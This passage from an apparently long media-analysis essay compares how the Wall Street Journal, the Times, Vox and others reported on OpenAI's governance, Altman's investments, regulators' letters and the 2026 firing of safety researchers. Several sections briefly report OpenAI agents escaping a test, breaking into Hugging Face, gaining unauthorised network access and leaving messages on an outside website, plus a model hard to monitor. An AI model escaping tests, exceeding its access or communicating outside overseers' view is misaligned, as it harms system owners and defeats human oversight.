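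Semafor connected the Republican inquiries to the Journal's report that week. Everyone who signed the letter to the SEC was a Republican (Montana Public Radio, 2026), and so is Comer. It is reasonable to ask whether politics played a part, especially during a trial in which Musk was attacking Altman's honesty. The best argument against a purely partisan explanation is the 2024 letter, in which two Democrats who had read an earlier Journal story asked for almost the same documents as Comer. OpenAI was nowhere near a stock-market listing at the time.

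The fullest public answers about Altman's conflicts have come from the Musk trial rather than from either letter. A stock market listing would bring more answers. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not decided when to go public as of 8 June, when it announced its confidential filing. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with insiders. Any listed company has to disclose such dealings, so the attorneys general were largely asking the SEC to enforce its existing rules strictly.

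According to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), the Journal published another investigation on 24 June that identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. The Chinese article is hostile enough to call OpenAI Altman's private cash machine in its title. It also describes the SEC as already investigating his investments, which seems to confuse a request for scrutiny with an investigation.

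### Where the Journal mattered less

Warren wrote to Altman again on 28 January 2026, this time about OpenAI's finances and the risk of a federal bailout. The letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites the Journal far more often than her earlier letter with Trahan.

| Letter to Altman | Footnotes citing the Journal | What the Journal supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Senator Warren, August 2024 | 6 of 40 | Altman's stakes and the new conflicts policy |
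| Office of Senator Warren, January 2026 | 17 of 55 | OpenAI's losses, staff pay and sales forecasts; an interview with its finance chief |
| House Oversight Committee, May 2026 | 5 of 9 | The Helion proposal and the 2023 directors' worries |

These counts are a rough guide at best. Most of the 2024 letter concerns whistleblowers and safety testing, for which Warren and Trahan relied mainly on The New York Times. But without the Journal, they would have had little basis for their questions about Altman's conflicts. The January 2026 letter did not depend on any single newspaper's reporting.

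Its immediate background was a Journal interview on 5 November 2025, in which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the government could provide a "backstop" for financing data centre chips. Asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly." After an outcry, Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. The Journal had got an executive to state the idea plainly and on the record, but OpenAI had already suggested loan guarantees for manufacturers in a public letter to the White House on 27 October, which Warren also cited. The episode also had little to do with who controls the company, since its subject was taxpayers' money.

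The Journal revealed the June 2026 subpoena from state attorneys general but had not prompted it. *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, a Tom's Hardware article that credits the Journal for the details, reports that OpenAI received the subpoena on 12 June and that 42 attorneys general were involved, led by Letitia James of New York. The states wanted documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps people using ChatGPT, its handling of health data and children, and its models' tendency to flatter users.

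These concerns came from reports of harm to users. Earlier that month, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI after two shootings, and a Canadian woman had sued over her daughter's suicide. OpenAI replied that it took the attorneys general's concerns "seriously". The public learned of the investigation sooner because of the Journal's story, but the states already had reasons to investigate and had issued a subpoena before it was published.

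In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks (Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states, 2026). Eight of them were among the ten who had written to the SEC in May. The attorneys general had several reasons to watch OpenAI, and the Journal's reporting mainly concerned one of them, Altman's investments.

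## How did the Journal compare with The New York Times, The Information and other outlets?

The Journal led the reporting on Altman's investments. Competitors published the central fact first on most other questions about how OpenAI is run. Vox, a general-interest news site, published the story that led OpenAI to change a policy fastest.

### The firing and the restructuring

Within a week of the 2023 firing, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about an AI breakthrough they thought could threaten humanity. Its unnamed sources said the letter was one of several factors in the firing, along with "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". Later evidence, including Toner's account and the WilmerHale summary, mostly goes against this explanation. Yet Warren and Trahan (2024) quoted the line about commercialisation to Altman the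 following August as part of the board's case against him, so an official citation is poor evidence that a story was right.

The Washington Post came closer, reporting in December 2023 that senior employees had complained to the board about Altman that autumn and alleged he had been psychologically abusive. That description remains an allegation from anonymous sources, but Sutskever's deposition later confirmed that the Post was right to trace the complaints to OpenAI's leadership. After The New York Times reported on Murati in March 2024, an attentive reader of both papers knew roughly who had complained. Hagey's excerpt added detail about the incidents a year later.

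The Journal was not the first to report on the restructuring either. The Information reported in June 2024 that Altman had told some shareholders he was considering a for-profit structure that the nonprofit's board would not control. On 25 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on such a plan and that Altman would receive equity. Jennings opened her review two weeks later. The timing makes the Reuters report the most likely prompt, but doesn't prove that it was.

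### Vox and the exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise the company. Those who broke the promise could lose all the shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back. Within a week of the first story, CNBC reported that OpenAI had sent a memo releasing former employees from the agreements.

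No Journal story about OpenAI has had such a clear effect. The fact was new, the company confirmed it, and the company acted on it within days. The agreements would have been hard to learn about any other way, because the people who knew about them had the most to lose by describing them.

In July, U.S. Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues took up the issue in a letter to OpenAI. They noted that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same itself. OpenAI answered on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff. It also mentioned an anonymous hotline for safety concerns, which it had introduced in March, before the Vox story. Whistleblowers had meanwhile complained to the SEC that the agreements broke federal law and that voluntary reform was not enough.

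A count of citations would miss most of this. The letter that Warren and Trahan sent Altman in August 2024 has 40 footnotes, some of which cite more than one outlet:

| Outlet | Footnotes | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 11 | Rushed safety testing; the SEC complaint and OpenAI's reply to senators |
| The New York Times | 9 | Microsoft's test in India; employees' open letter about safety |
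| The Journal | 6 | Altman's investments; the new conflicts policy |
| Reuters | 3 | The alleged breakthrough; OpenAI's deal with Reddit |
| Vox | 2 | The exit agreements |
| CNBC | 2 | Toner's interview; the memo releasing former staff |

The letter cites Vox in only two footnotes, although three of its five sets of questions concern whistleblowers and the agreements Vox exposed. Nine of the eleven footnotes citing the Post point to two documents the newspaper had put online. Officials could quote those documents directly, without relying on a reporter's anonymous sources.

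The letter also offers some support for the Times's reporting. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft first denied the unapproved GPT-4 test in India, then admitted it after a former employee's account and pressure from the press.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Over the next two months, outlets other than the Journal broke most of the stories about safety at the company. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) credited the Financial Times with the news that OpenAI's head of ethics had left, and Wired with a separate report on the alignment teams.

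OpenAI disputed the Preparedness story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site TNW. TNW had repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that it should have asked. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks. The disagreement is largely over whether that amounts to disbanding the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

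Some of the most important evidence that summer came from outside newsrooms. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Altman on 9 September (Blumenthal, 2026) has six footnotes, and only one cites a newspaper, The New York Times, for the claim that OpenAI had limited outside investigators to a week of data. The letter also quotes Time magazine but does not cite the Journal. The other footnotes cite online posts and findings by researchers, and a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. One group of researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 messages from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website.

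Another footnote cites an X post by Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, about how hard it was to monitor the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 October the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, credits the Journal with reporting the dismissals first.

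The Journal reported the dismissals first, but Bloomberg published its own story the same day, adding that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. By early that afternoon, OpenAI had also told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three broke its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Within hours there was no doubt that the dismissals had happened, but OpenAI did not publish any evidence for its reasons.

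The researchers replied a week later in a four-page letter, and each added an explanation on X. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets these out:

- Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during its investigation, said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
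- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The three fired OpenAI employees denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, which had published a story on the subject on 1 September. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to restrict outside auditors. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they called the company's reasons for firing them pretexts, which OpenAI denied.

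OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Korbak's account contradicts OpenAI's, but he said the company never put its reason in writing, so outsiders cannot check it. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The accusation against Wang, as she describes it, has nothing to do with METR, which is a reason to consider the three cases separately.

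OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before, and The Information broke that news. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The reporters relied on one unnamed person and could not say what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had removed sensitive material from a document about safety planning and sent it to outside researchers for comment. In both cases, the first report named the dismissed employees, and their own accounts came later.

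Other outlets then asked different questions. On 2 October Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which used internal Slack messages to describe a dispute between Brockman and staff. The article's account begins in June, when Kwon, now chief strategy officer, showed employees a draft blog post about AI policy. The dispute is evidence that staff could still push back against a senior executive a few months before the dismissals. The messages also gave readers a firmer source than recollections from unnamed insiders.

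The Fortune article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argued that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI had reportedly known for months about its agents' use of the German website, but disclosed it only after independent researchers found it. But Nolan did not treat the dismissed employees as obvious whistleblowers. She quoted Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who said that California law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or within their company, but not those who go to the press or to private groups such as METR.

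Representative Greg Casar quickly called the dismissals "outrageous", said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and promised to send the company "a demand for transparency". He was reacting to press coverage that began with the Journal, but Bloomberg published the same day, so he would probably have heard the news anyway. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI that week, but the subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents and was part of a broader inquiry, so there is no reason to credit the Journal's story for it.

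### Who reads the stories

The Journal's readers include many investors and executives, and its best OpenAI stories tend to cover what interests them: ownership stakes, valuations, contracts and who profits. Paywalls also limit what people see. A non-subscriber who opens The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* learns that Brockman told the chief revenue officer in August that her time at the company was ending, but reaches the paywall before the part about the showdown over safety.

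Vox, NPR and the Associated Press reach people who don't subscribe to the Journal. Scoops often come out when only one side is talking, and the Journal's first readers had OpenAI's account of the October dismissals a week before the researchers replied. Anyone who first read about the dismissals in the AP or NPR stories on 9 October saw OpenAI's accusation next to the researchers' denial.

### Commercial ties to OpenAI

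News Corp, which owns the Journal, and The New York Times both have a financial interest in what happens to OpenAI. The Journal reported that News Corp's licensing deal with OpenAI, announced in May 2024, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. Both companies deny the allegation. Readers might therefore expect the Journal to favor OpenAI and the Times to be harsh on it. Both newspapers routinely disclose these interests in their stories about OpenAI.

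The published stories give little support to either suspicion. The Journal published its first investigation of Altman's investments twelve days after News Corp announced its deal, and returned to the subject twice in 2026. On 30 September 2026 another News Corp title, the New York Post, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's admission supports one of the Times's most damaging claims, about the test in India, and the sworn evidence supports the Times's report on Murati.

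Licensing deals with OpenAI are also too common to explain much about an outlet's coverage, and they did not reliably bring gentle treatment. Vox's parent company signed one in the same month that Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. The Financial Times had signed one in April 2024, and Condé Nast, which owns Wired and The New Yorker, followed in August. The New Yorker published its own long investigation of Altman in April 2026.

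None of this rules out subtler effects. Readers can't see when a newspaper drops a story or softens a headline, and a lawsuit could influence which stories an editor pursues even when every fact in them is right. Stronger evidence would have to come from internal emails, reporters willing to describe how their editors behaved, or a systematic comparison of how the two newspapers covered the same facts before and after December 2023 and May 2024.
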